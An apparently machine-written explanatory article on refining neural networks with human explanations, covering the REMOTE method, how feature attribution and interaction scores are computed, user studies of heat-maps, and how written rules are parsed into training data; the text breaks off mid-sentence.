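# Refining neural networks with people's written explanations of how features should interact

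## What does it mean to correct a network by explaining how its features should interact?

Explanation regularisation is a family of methods for training neural networks in which people supply both the right answers and some account of which parts of an input should count towards them. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes these parameters until the network's outputs on example inputs are close to the right answers. Explanation regularisation adds a penalty that also pushes the network towards the human account. This account is usually a set of highlighted words or image regions. People can also write it in ordinary language, which lets them describe how one part of the input should affect how much another part counts, something they can't show by highlighting.

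The fullest method of the written kind is REMOTE, which Yao, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Refining Language Models with Compositional Explanations*, introduced with an example from hate-speech detection. A classifier (a network that sorts inputs into categories, here hateful and not hateful) receives a sentence in which the phrase "to be a failure" modifies the word "Sweden". The classifier wrongly passes the sentence as not hateful. An annotator then looks at a heat-map, which shows the sentence with each word coloured by how far it pushed the output one way or the other. Two words look wrong. "Sweden" counts too heavily as a sign of hate, although the name of a country is no evidence of hate in itself, and "failure" counts too little. The annotator asks for "Sweden" to become neutral and for "failure" to weigh more. (Whether such a sentence really is hateful is a judgement the annotator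 brings. The method takes it as given.)

The two requests have to be met together. If the classifier merely stopped treating "Sweden" as a sign of hate, its total would presumably drop further towards "not hateful" and the mistake would get worse. And "failure" is not a sign of hate in a sentence about a failed exam. The annotator objects to how the writer applies one phrase to the other, which a list of words with corrected weights leaves out.

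### What a network learns from answers alone

The loss is a number that measures how wrong a network's outputs are during training. The usual loss for classifiers is small when the network gives the right category a high probability and grows steeply as that probability approaches zero. Training computes the loss on a batch of examples, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Fine-tuning continues this process on a network that already works, using a smaller, more specific set of examples. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned general-purpose language models on posts from Stormfront, a white-supremacist site, among other data, and then applied the classifiers to posts from the social network Gab. They call the classifier to be corrected the source model and the new kind of text the target domain.

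An ordinary loss does not depend on why an answer is right. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) showed this with tiny coloured images that two rules classify equally well. One rule uses the four corner pixels and the other uses three pixels in the top row. Their network learned the corner rule every time they restarted training. More images labelled the same way could not have switched it to the other rule, because both rules give the same labels.

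A network trained on real data may learn a rule that no expert would accept. Ross and colleagues cite a hospital model, described by Caruana and colleagues in 2015, that predicted how likely pneumonia patients were to return to hospital. It had learned that asthma lowers the risk. Asthma actually raises the danger, but the asthmatic patients in the records had received better care from the start. The association was real in the data, but it would have been a terrible reason to send a patient home. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar problem with images. About half of the harmless skin lesions in a widely used collection appear beside a coloured patch and none of the cancerous ones do, so a network trained on the collection learns to look for patches.

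The patch, the asthma entry and the word "Sweden" are all features, parts of an input that can each have their own score. A spurious pattern is a feature, or a combination of features, that a model uses even though it is not a valid reason for the answer. People find spurious patterns using attribution scores, which measure how much each feature contributed to the output on one input. A heat map shows these scores as colours.

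Attribution scores are less reliable than a heat-map's colours suggest, because they depend on how each method defines an absent feature or which neutral input it uses for comparison. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that all methods rely on such assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. An annotator who corrects a heat-map is therefore correcting one method's estimate of what the network relied on.

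### Why "not good" needs more than two scores

Even a perfectly reliable score for each word would leave something out. Take two toy networks that rate short reviews, with positive numbers for favourable and zero for an empty text:

| | "good" | "not" | "not good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding network | +1 | −3 | −2 |
| Negating network | +3 | −1 | −2 |

Both networks rate "not good" at −2. The Shapley value, a common attribution method, divides that −2 between the two words by averaging each word's effect over the orders in which the words could be added. For both networks, "not" receives −3 and "good" receives +1. (In the negating network, "good" adds 3 to an empty text but subtracts 1 when "not" is already there, and the average is 1.) The heat-maps are therefore identical, even though the adding network does not model negation at all. It has learned to treat "not" as a negative word, and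 if it combines "not" with other words the same way, it will rate "not bad" below "bad".

Changing the adding network's word weights cannot fix it, because each word has one fixed weight and the network adds the weights up. "Not" would need a negative weight to make "not good" negative and a positive weight to make "not bad" positive. The two networks differ in their interaction score, which measures how much one feature's contribution changes when another feature is present. In the adding network, "good" contributes +1 with or without "not", so the score is 0. In the negating network, "not" changes the contribution of "good" from +3 to −1, so the score is −4.

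Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, use negation as a test. Negation should appear as an interaction between the negating word and the word it modifies, and if no such interaction is detectable, "the network needs fixing". Single-word scores can also lead to a bad correction. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, give the example "Her acting never fails to impress", where single-word methods score both "never" and "fails" as positive. Someone who saw only those scores might well ask for "fails" to become negative. But the model had read the sentence correctly, and hiding "never" changed its output from positive to negative.

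Interactions can involve more than two features. In "not very good", an example from *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (Singh, Ha and Yu, 2021), "very" strengthens "good", and "not" then reverses "very good".

### Labels, rationales and written rules

Someone who has read the Sweden sentence could give the network the label "hateful". This is quick, and annotators in the REMOTE study needed about 12 seconds for a hate-speech label. But Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues (2018), in *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations*, point out that a label with two possible values carries only one bit of information, however long the annotator spent reading. The learning algorithm still has to work out which of the example's many features were responsible for the label, and it usually needs a lot of examples to do so.

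A rationale, the set of words or regions that a person marks as the reason for a label, narrows down which features a model should rely on. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, asked annotators to highlight the phrases in film reviews that would persuade someone to see the film or to stay away. For three of their four annotators, this took roughly twice as long as labelling alone, even though they marked between 5 and 11 phrases per review on average. The researchers then deleted highlighted phrases from copies of each review and required the classifier to be less confident about the copies than about the original. With the largest training set, this raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%.

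A highlight conveys little besides location, though. In the same study, one annotator marked "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as a reason for a positive verdict, and another highlighted part of it in support of a negative one. They disagreed about how the concession bears on the praise, which highlighting cannot express. Hancock and colleagues observe that highlighting also cannot mark a missing word or a condition that at least two words be present. Recent work tries to keep more of what annotators mark. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) compares training on yes-or-no rationales with training on "soft" ones, but a soft rationale is still a set of weights on single words.

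Written rules can state relations. For the task of spotting married couples in news articles, one explanation that Hancock and colleagues collected gives the label "true" because "the phrase 'her husband' is within three words of person 2". A program can check that condition on thousands of other sentences, whereas a highlight applies only to the sentence it was made on. This rule concerns only which label is correct, but the explanations in REMOTE also cover how features should count. Yao and colleagues call them compositional explanations because each one joins several simple statements. A statement can assert that a feature exists (X is "Sweden"), describe it (X is a place, Y is a negative word), or relate it to another feature (Y modifies X). The annotator adds a label and refinement advice on which attribution or interaction scores should go up or down. For the opening example, an annotator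 might state that X is "Sweden", Y is "failure", and Y modifies X, then label the sentence hateful and advise lowering the score of X and raising the score of Y.

Rules also have limits. Writing one took the hate-speech annotators 25 seconds on average, on top of 12 seconds for the label and 5 for inspecting the heat-map. The advice gives a direction but no amount, which may be as much as people can honestly offer. Ross and colleagues designed their penalty to shrink the influence of irrelevant features, partly because they could not know in advance how large the influence of relevant ones should be. A rule also covers only what its writer noticed and what the software can interpret. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) cites a study by Hase and Bansal in which highlights improved a fine-tuned model on a retrieval task more than free-text explanations did. Free text is looser than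 a rule that a program can execute, so the result does not show whether highlights would also outperform REMOTE's rules, but it is a reason not to assume that richer input always teaches a model more.

### The general objective

Whichever form the human account takes, it enters training in much the same way. Rieger and colleagues write the general form as

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(X),\, y\big) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}\big(\text{expl}_\theta(X),\, \text{expl}_X\big)$$

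Here $X$ stands for the inputs, $y$ for their correct labels, and $f_\theta(X)$ for the output of the network $f$ with parameters $\theta$. The first term, $\mathcal{L}$, is the ordinary task loss, which measures the gap between outputs and labels. The second term contains the explanation loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}$, which measures the gap between $\text{expl}_\theta(X)$, the scores that an attribution or interaction method computes for the current network, and $\text{expl}_X$, the scores people think it should have. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the explanation loss relative to the task loss, and "$\arg\min$" means that training looks for the parameters $\hat{\theta}$ that minimize the weighted sum.

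In the skin-cancer case, $\text{expl}_\theta(X)$ is the importance of the coloured patch and $\text{expl}_X$ is zero, so any importance the network gives to patches adds to the penalty. For a rule about two phrases, the pair's interaction score replaces the patch's importance. REMOTE adds a penalty for attribution scores to one for interaction scores and multiplies the sum by a single weight.

Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives ordinary training, while a very large $\lambda$ can let the network keep the penalty low but get the answers wrong. Ross and colleagues advise a value that brings the two terms to a similar order of magnitude, which was 1000 for most of their experiments. Yao and colleagues varied theirs between 0.003 and 0.03 in a sensitivity test. These values differ so much because the two groups penalise different quantities on different scales, so a weight from one method can't guide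 the choice of weight in another. Both penalties are soft, meaning that a network may still use a penalised feature if the gain in accuracy outweighs the penalty. Ross and colleagues intended this because human annotations may themselves be imprecise.

The formula assumes that the scores faithfully describe what the network does and that people's explanations are correct. If the scores are unfaithful, training could improve them without changing the network's behaviour much. Rieger and colleagues also warn that "using wrong or biased explanations will yield a wrong and biased model", just as wrong labels would.

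The same form is still in use. In *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026) added an explanation loss to classifiers for English and for Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English common on Indian social media. The best of the four ways they tried of scoring words modestly raised F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms, from 0.82 to 0.84 in English and from 0.83 to 0.85 in Hinglish. People again only marked words and did not explain how the words combine.

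### Where the approach came from

REMOTE combines two lines of work. The older one began in 2007, when Zaidan and colleagues used annotators' rationales to guide a classifier simpler than a neural network. In 2017, Ross and colleagues brought human annotations into the loss of neural networks by penalising gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each feature. Rieger and colleagues extended the penalty to groups of features and their interactions, in work first released in 2019 and published at a conference in 2020.

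The other line of work concerns language. In 2018, Hancock and colleagues turned written explanations into rules that label new examples automatically. REMOTE followed in 2021, in a paper first titled "Refining Neural Networks with Compositional Explanations". It used written explanations both to produce labels and to set targets for the scores of features. Yao and colleagues believed it was the first method to use complex human explanations to supervise individual features.

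## How is an interaction between features measured and shown to people?

REMOTE measures the interaction between two phrases by computing the attribution score of one phrase twice, first in the full sentence and then with the other phrase masked, and taking the difference. The meaning of that difference therefore depends on the attribution method. Yao and colleagues trained with integrated gradients and with sampling-and-occlusion (SOC). Plain occlusion is a special case of SOC and the easiest of the three to check by hand.

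### Scoring one phrase

Occlusion replaces a phrase with padding (blank filler tokens) and records how far the output moves:

$$\phi(p;x) = f(x) - f(x_{-p})$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's score for one category on the sentence $x$, and $x_{-p}$ is the same sentence with the phrase $p$ blanked out. Because the other words stay the same, the score describes what $p$ adds to this particular sentence.

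Integrated gradients starts from a neutral text $x'$, such as a row of padding tokens, and moves gradually to the real sentence:

$$\phi(w_i;x) = (w_i - w_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial w_i}\,d\alpha$$

A network represents each word $w_i$ as a list of numbers, so it can process a text that is 30% of the way from padding to the sentence, even though nobody could read it. As this fraction, $\alpha$, rises from 0 to 1, every word changes at once. At each point the gradient measures how sensitive the output is to word $i$, and the integral adds up these sensitivities. The method fixes only the two endpoints and the straight line between them. The scores of all the words sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, which isn't guaranteed for occlusion scores.

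SOC is occlusion repeated over many versions of the phrase's surroundings:

$$\phi(p;x) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{\hat{x}_\delta \in S}\Big[f(x_{-\delta};\hat{x}_\delta) - f(x_{-\{\delta,p\}};\hat{x}_\delta;0_p)\Big]$$

The symbol $\delta$ stands for the words within a set distance of $p$. A language model generates replacements $\hat{x}_\delta$ for these words, while words further away stay fixed. $S$ is the set of replacements, and $0_p$ means padding in place of $p$. The average is meant to describe the phrase independently of its particular neighbours. If the distance is zero, there is nothing to replace, and SOC becomes occlusion.

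All three methods need a stand-in for a missing word. Sarpong and Commey distinguish two ways of choosing one. The first uses a reference value regardless of the rest of the input, and the second uses values that fit the remaining features. The two agree only when the features are independent, which words in a sentence are not.

### Scoring a pair

For two phrases $p$ and $q$, Yao and colleagues define the interaction score as

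$$\psi(p,q;x) = \phi(p;x) - \phi(p;x_{-q})$$

This is the attribution score of $p$ minus its attribution score once $q$ is masked. Take an invented sentence that contains "not good", and a classifier that scores how positive the sentence is:

| Version of the sentence | Positive score |
|---|---|
| Intact | 0.2 |
| "not" masked | 0.9 |
| "good" masked | 0.4 |
| Both masked | 0.5 |

"Good" contributes 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2 when "not" is in place and 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4 when "not" is masked. The interaction score is the difference between these contributions, −0.2 − 0.4 = −0.6. The score is the same when calculated from the contributions of "not", which are −0.7 with "good" in place and −0.1 with "good" masked.

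The agreement is no accident. Written out in full, the occlusion version is

$$\psi(p,q;x) = f(x) - f(x_{-p}) - f(x_{-q}) + f(x_{-p,-q})$$

and swapping $p$ and $q$ only swaps the two middle terms. This quantity is a second-order difference, a change in a change. The same sum gave −4 for the negating network in the earlier toy example.

With integrated gradients, the interaction score between two features can depend on which one is masked. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) uses the example $f = x_1 + x_1x_2^2$. With both inputs set to 1 and the baseline set to 0, masking $x_2$ lowers the attribution score of $x_1$ from 4/3 to 1, so the interaction score is 1/3. Masking $x_1$ lowers the attribution score of $x_2$ from 2/3 to 0, so the interaction score is 2/3. Occlusion gives an interaction score of 1 in both cases.

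The two smaller numbers add up to the occlusion score. This always happens when there are only two features, because integrated gradients divides the whole change in output between them. If "not good" were the entire text, its two interaction scores would sum to −0.6, but they could be −0.3 each or −0.1 and −0.5. In longer sentences, even the sum can differ from the occlusion score. Unequal scores are awkward for REMOTE, because its penalty runs over unordered pairs of phrases. Someone using integrated gradients has to decide which phrase counts as $p$, and a written request for two phrases to interact more strongly doesn't specify which.

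SOC also loses the symmetry, but because each score averages over replacements for the neighbours of only one phrase. Suppose two phrases are far enough apart that neither is in the other's neighbourhood, and a word next to the second phrase strengthens the interaction. SOC keeps that word when it calculates the score from the first phrase but replaces it when it calculates the score from the second, so the results might be −0.6 and −0.2.

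The formula has a more basic problem with adjacent words, as in "not good". With a neighbourhood of one word or more, SOC replaces "not" before it scores "good", so the real "not" cannot affect the score. The formula can capture negation here only if the software exempts $q$, the word "not", from replacement.

### Averaging over contexts

Occlusion measures the interaction between a pair of features in only one context, with the rest of the sentence left in place. Suppose a post contains three insults, and a classifier outputs 1 if it finds at least one of them and 0 otherwise. Masking one or two of the insults doesn't change the output, so every attribution score is 0, and so is every interaction score (1 − 1 − 1 + 1). The heat-map would be blank, even though the classifier flagged the post entirely because of the insults.

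Shapley-type interaction indices avoid this by averaging the second-order difference over many contexts. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, give a general formula, which for a pair of features $i$ and $j$ becomes

$$\psi_{\{i,j\}} = \sum_{T \subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}} w(|T|)\,\Big[v(T\cup\{i,j\}) - v(T\cup\{i\}) - v(T\cup\{j\}) + v(T)\Big]$$

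$N$ is the set of all $n$ features, and $v(T)$ is the output when only the features in $T$ are present. The bracket is the same difference as in the "not good" example, computed in the context $T$. REMOTE's score with occlusion is the single term in which $T$ contains all the other words.

The indices differ in their weights $w$. The Banzhaf interaction index weights all contexts equally, at $1/2^{n-2}$ each. The Shapley interaction index gives each size of context the same total weight, so a context of size $t$ gets $1/\big[(n-1)\binom{n-2}{t}\big]$. For two of the three insults, there are only two contexts. With the third insult present, the difference is 0, and with it absent, the difference is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Both indices give −0.5, which is negative because the insults duplicate each other. The Shapley-Taylor index puts more weight on small contexts and gives −0.67. So even people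 who agree on averaging over contexts can get different numbers from the same network.

Most of the contexts used in averaging are fragments of a sentence that no one would write, so the network's output on them may be a poor guide to its behaviour on real posts. Occlusion also creates odd inputs, but it leaves most of the sentence unchanged.

Baniecki and colleagues apply the same averaging to attribution scores. Their "meta-attribution" is the average effect of feature $j$ on the attribution score of feature $i$, with $i$ always present. REMOTE's definition is again one term of that average. Meta-attribution works with any attribution method. Under integrated gradients it is not symmetric, and they treat the asymmetry as information about which feature modifies which. This might suit language, in which "not" modifies "good" rather than the reverse, though the direction of a gradient-based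 score is not guaranteed to follow the grammar.

### Why listing every combination is infeasible

An exact Shapley-type score needs the network's output on every subset of the features. A sentence of 20 words has 1,048,576 subsets, and one of 30 words has over a billion. *TT-FSI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) presents a faster algorithm for computing faithful Shapley interactions, the scores that best reproduce the outputs across all subsets under a particular weighting. For 20 features the algorithm takes under 10 seconds, and on the paper's benchmarks it was up to 280 times faster than a baseline. But it needs the million or so outputs to be computed first, and for a language model that is the slow part.

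There can also be too many scores to compute. A hundred features form 4,950 pairs, which is manageable, but over 79 million sets of up to five. SPEX, the method behind the "never fails" example, avoids scoring every set by assuming that only a few have much influence. Kang and colleagues choose which words to mask using an error-correcting code, a scheme for repairing messages damaged in transmission. Each influential set of words then produces a recognisable pattern in the network's outputs, which a decoder uses to identify the set. The result is a surrogate, a short formula that predicts the network's output from which words are present.

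They judge the surrogate by its faithfulness,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_S \big(\hat f(S) - f(S)\big)^2}{\sum_S \big(f(S) - \bar f\big)^2}$$

where $S$ runs over masking patterns, $\hat f$ is the surrogate and $\bar f$ is the network's average output. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average every time. On 10,000 random masks per input, SPEX was up to about 20% more faithful than methods that score features singly. On inputs short enough for exhaustive methods, it performed about as well as the best of them.

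Some evidence also suggests that the interactions make sense to people. In HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, people marked the sentences needed for each answer. SPEX's highest-ranked interactions overlapped with those sentences more than the interactions from two exhaustive methods did. In one case with 128 sentences, its top three-way interaction was between exactly the three that people had marked.

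For 100 features, though, SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model to explain one input. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced this roughly tenfold at equal faithfulness in tests on sentiment classification and image captioning. It uses the fact that influential combinations of features tend to contain smaller influential ones. If a set of three words is influential, its pairs usually are too. In the paper's samples, on average more than 80% of the sets made by dropping one feature from an influential set were also influential. Decision trees capture this nested structure well, so ProxySPEX runs the model on randomly masked copies of the input, fits an ensemble of small trees to the outputs, and extracts the interactions from the trees.

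Across four datasets, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than a linear model with one weight per feature. The linear model stopped improving as the number of masked copies grew, which suggests that it was missing interactions. SPEX matched the linear model only when it had many masked copies to learn from. These faithfulness figures come from random masks that hide about half the input on average. A high figure therefore shows that the surrogate predicts the model's response to partly hidden inputs, but the score for a particular pair could still be wrong.

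ProxySHAP, a 2026 method from Thies and colleagues, improves on ProxySPEX. It also fits trees, but it extracts the interaction indices from them exactly and far more quickly. It can then estimate the trees' error and add a correction. Over 54 datasets, it had lower error than ProxySPEX and the strongest regression-based method, with both small and large numbers of model runs, and it worked with more than 1,000 features. The correction has random error that grows with the number of features and the size of the interactions. It can make the estimates worse for longer inputs, so the researchers recommend it mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features.

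### Which scores can go into a training loss

A penalty has to be cheap, because training recomputes it constantly, and differentiable, because training needs to know how each parameter affects it.

| Interaction score | Work required | Same from both sides? | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 4 outputs per pair | Yes | Training, inspection |
| SOC with K replacements | 4K outputs per pair | Not in general | Training, inspection |
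| Integrated gradients with K steps | 2K gradients per pair | Not in general | Training, inspection |
| Exact Shapley-type index | 2ⁿ outputs for n features | Yes | Inspecting short inputs |
| SPEX, ProxySPEX, ProxySHAP | Often thousands of outputs per input | Yes | Inspection |

Occlusion and SOC scores are sums and differences of outputs, so ordinary training can handle them. Integrated gradients already contains a gradient, and the training step has to differentiate it again. That takes more memory and time but is feasible. (Contextual decomposition, which Rieger and colleagues used for their penalty, tracks the contribution of a chosen group of words through the network's layers.)

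Yao and colleagues report about 50 seconds per iteration with their penalty and 30 without it. The added time stayed this low because they compute only the scores that a written explanation mentions. In one of their hate-speech settings, 291 of the 370 sentences that matched an explanation had a target for just one phrase or one pair.

The methods that search for interactions would need far more computation than occlusion. REMOTE trains on batches of 32 sentences. At 2,000 model runs per sentence, roughly the ProxySPEX figure for 100 features, one batch would need 64,000 runs. Occlusion would need 128 if each sentence had one pair to correct. A fitted tree also provides no useful gradient, because a small change in the network either leaves the tree's splits unchanged or makes them jump. Averaging the occlusion difference over a few random contexts instead would stay differentiable and catch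 some of the redundancy in the three-insult example, but it would make training noisier.

Baniecki and colleagues note two problems with Integrated Hessians, a method that applies integrated gradients to its own output and seems a natural candidate because it consists entirely of derivatives. The second derivatives it needs are zero in standard networks built from ReLU units, whose response consists of straight-line pieces, and the method takes too much computation to be practical for large inputs.

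### What the annotators saw

REMOTE measures interactions during training, but its annotators never saw them. In Yao and colleagues' interface, the annotator first reads the sentence and enters 1 for hateful or 0 for not hateful. They then press a button to see the classifier's prediction and a heat-map produced with SOC, which shows spans that push towards hate in red and those that push away from it in blue. If the colours look wrong, the annotator can open a form with a second button. There they type in the phrases, describe them if necessary, pick an action for each from a menu, and fill in a field for "observed relations" between them.

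There is no map of the interactions between pairs of features, so an annotator has to guess whether the network combines two phrases properly. When the annotator writes that one phrase modifies another, they are describing the grammar of the sentence.

The "not good" example shows how hard that guess can be. Its occlusion heat-map would colour "not" at −0.7 and "good" at −0.2. An annotator might ask for "good" to count as more positive, even though the classifier handles the phrase correctly. A heat-map that also scores whole spans does, in principle, contain the interaction. Masking both words together moves the output from 0.2 to 0.5, so the span scores 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, and the two word scores minus the span score give the interaction, −0.7 − 0.2 + 0.3 = −0.6. But an annotator is unlikely to work this out from shades of blue, and a single span cannot cover two phrases at opposite ends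 of a sentence.

Annotators found something to correct in about 15% of the hate-speech posts and 62% of the film-review sentences they labelled. No one can tell how many faults they missed, because the faults weren't known in advance.

### Can people find faults with heat-maps?

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, avoided that problem by introducing the faults themselves. In collections of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, they marked the training images of one category with a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, then trained networks on each collection. They counted a network as faulty if adding the mark to other images switched its prediction to that category more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it did so less than 10% of the time. They then compared heat-maps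 from four attribution methods using a visual similarity measure that is close to 0 for two random images and 1 for identical ones.

When the tag was in the image and the network relied on it, the heat-maps had a similarity of 0.47 to 0.88 to the correct answer, a map highlighting only the tag. So the methods could confirm a fault that someone already suspected. But heat-maps from normal networks, which ignored the tag, had a similarity of 0.41 to 0.81 to the same map. An annotator who saw the tag highlighted could easily "correct" a network that had nothing wrong with it. None of the methods dealt reliably with the blur.

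Someone who does not suspect the tag may only look at images without one. On these images, heat-maps from faulty and normal networks differed somewhat, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the four methods. This difference is little help because users usually have no normal network to compare theirs with, and a heat-map cannot highlight a tag that is missing from the image.

The researchers also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Each participant rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals and left the other group unwarned. Some participants saw heat-maps, some saw scores for named concepts such as stripes, some saw the most influential training images, and a control group saw only predictions.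 These were the median ratings for the faulty classifiers:

| Shown to participants | Unwarned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Heat-maps | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective for participants who had not been warned, and that only concept scores led warned participants to reject the faulty classifiers. That is fair, although the heat-maps did move the median answer from around "probably yes" to the middle of the scale, where people are unsure but have not found the fault.

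How far this applies to REMOTE is debatable. The study used images, and a suspicious word is easier to notice and name than a blur. Adebayo and colleagues mention related work on text in which the usefulness of attribution methods varied with the task and the type of spurious signal. REMOTE's annotators were also closer to the warned group, since hate-speech classifiers were already known to be oversensitive to the names of social groups. The annotators were three computer science graduate students who checked each other's explanations, so their results are not evidence for Yao and colleagues' belief that lay people could use the interface. Adebayo and colleagues' study gives most reason to worry about unfamiliar faults, and a fault in how a model combines two phrases is likely to be less familiar than giving one word too much weight.

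### Displays that do show interactions

One possible remedy is to show the interactions directly. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. Single-word scores attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". The interaction display showed a four-way combination of both occurrences with "pulling" and "lever" that pushed towards the wrong answer, which suggests that the model was reacting to the wording of the familiar puzzle. For a photograph of a dog with a basketball, a similar display linked the image regions showing the dog to those showing the ball. An annotator could write a much more precise correction from either interaction display than from a heat-map. But the researchers say that reading through interactions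 by hand is slow and that better displays are needed, and they did not test theirs on users.

The studies that involved users are small and mostly concern tables of data. In *EUCA* (2021), a study of explanations for non-experts, participants saw a heat map with one feature on each axis, such as age and body weight for diabetes risk. Only a few could interpret it correctly. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021), a survey, called for better ways to visualise interactions and more advanced user studies.

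Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke (2025), in *FINCH*, tried to make interactions easier to follow by adding one feature at a time. In their example of bicycle rentals, the user first sees a curve of predicted rentals by hour, with peaks at rush hour. Adding "weekend" draws a second curve without the peaks, and adding "winter" draws a third, with the difference from the previous curve shaded. Each curve uses only real records similar to the case in question, which avoids impossible combinations such as July in winter. Five machine-learning experts tried the tool and gave it 82 out of 100 for usability. But all five struggled with another view, which separates a feature's own effect from its interaction with the features already chosen, and only three eventually felt that they understood it. REMOTE's two penalties rely on this same distinction.

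Showing people a word in context may work better than showing them scores. *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (2024) tested people on words that a sentiment classifier uses in an unexpected direction, such as "problems" (presumably because satisfied customers write "no problems"). Without help, participants guessed the direction correctly 50% of the time, which is chance. Their guesses improved significantly when they saw patterns in which the word occurs, but not when they saw example texts. Only the examples improved their judgement of whether the classifier should treat the word as strong evidence. Both kinds of help made people more likely to come up with valid situations in which the word would point in the unexpected direction. REMOTE's annotators need a similar skill, because they have to describe when a word should count differently. Its interface could easily show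 them a few other posts containing the suspicious word, without computing any interaction scores.

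## How does a written explanation become training data?

An explanation collected with REMOTE's form covers a single sentence, far too little to retrain a network on. So REMOTE translates the explanation into a logic rule and uses it to search unlabelled text from the target domain for sentences with the same fault. It then attaches a label and the annotator's advice to each sentence it finds. Yao and colleagues illustrate the steps with a line about a film, "They prove more distressing than attractive."

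### From a heat-map to a rule

A sentiment classifier rates the line as positive, and the heat-map gives "distressing" a low score. The annotator labels the line negative and describes the spurious pattern in terms of three words, X, Y and Z, using all three kinds of statement that REMOTE accepts:

| Kind of statement | In this explanation | Other examples |
|---|---|---|
| A feature exists | X is "distressing", Y is "than", Z is "attractive" | X is "Sweden" |
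| A feature has a property | X is negative, Z is positive | X is a person, X is a verb |
| Two features stand in a relation | X comes right before Y, and Y right before Z | X is the subject of Y, X modifies Y |

The annotator then adds the refinement advice, which is to raise the attribution score of X.

REMOTE turns the description into the "if" part of a rule and the advice into the "then" part. Because the advice refers to X and not to "distressing", it can apply to other sentences. One match is "Self-flagellation is more depressing than entertaining", where "depressing" is X and "entertaining" is Z. REMOTE labels this sentence negative and attaches the advice to raise the score of "depressing". The label is noisy because no person has checked it.

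The translation uses a combinatory categorial grammar, which gives every expression a fragment of logic and a category. The category determines what the expression can combine with on its left and right. "Is immediately before", for example, takes a feature on each side and yields a condition on their positions. The parser joins neighbouring fragments until one formula covers the whole statement. It uses a hand-made lexicon that maps 301 common expressions to 83 predicates, the conditions a rule can contain. A second lexicon maps the predicates to 25 code functions that check them. For example, "political", "religious" and "nationality" all map to the same predicate, whose function checks whether a word names a national, religious or political group.

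Yao and colleagues checked the parser's output by hand and found that it had translated about 85% of the explanations correctly at the first attempt. Some failures came from gaps in the lexicon. For instance, the parser ignored the statement "X is religion" if the lexicon lacked the word "religion". Every explanation parsed correctly after the researchers updated the lexicon, but this shows only that people can patch a lexicon for about a hundred explanations. A fairer figure is the 92.2% that parsed correctly among 116 new explanations, for which they left the lexicon unchanged. These still concerned the same hate-speech datasets and followed the same guidelines. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that typos and unfamiliar words could cause problems when annotators stray from the guidelines.

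REMOTE also runs each rule on the sentence that prompted it and discards the rule if it doesn't match. This catches some bad translations, but it can't detect a condition the annotator forgot. The example explanation omits "more", so "They prove less distressing than attractive" would also fit the rule and receive the wrong label.

### Finding sentences that fit

Three modules apply a rule to a new sentence. The individuality module looks for words that can take the places of X, Y and Z. The interaction module checks the relations between those words, and the compositionality module combines the results with "and" and "or".

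In strict matching, a sentence either meets a condition or fails it. Yao and colleagues are inconsistent about how strict this is. At one point they write that a sentence must contain the exact words "distressing" and "attractive". Elsewhere they say the individuality module accepts a word of the same type if the exact word is missing. Two words count as the same type if they are the same kind of name, have the same sentiment in a published word list, play the same grammatical role, or both appear on a list of identity terms, such as "women", or on a list of hateful words.

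The interaction module treats relations as distances. For "X is within three words of Y", it counts words. For "X modifies Y", it counts steps in a dependency tree, a diagram that links each word to the word it grammatically depends on. This count can't distinguish modification from other grammatical relations, because a verb and its subject are also one step apart. A post in which an insult is close to "Sweden" in the tree but doesn't describe Sweden could therefore pass a check that the annotator meant for insults that do.

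Soft matching replaces these yes-or-no checks with scores. For words, it uses BERT, a language model that represents each phrase as a list of numbers, which varies with the context. The individuality module picks the phrases whose lists are most similar to the original phrase's. Words with opposite meanings often occur in similar contexts, so BERT may represent them similarly. The statement "X is negative", which looks redundant when X is "distressing", should therefore help to keep "delightful" from replacing "distressing".

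For distances, the score is

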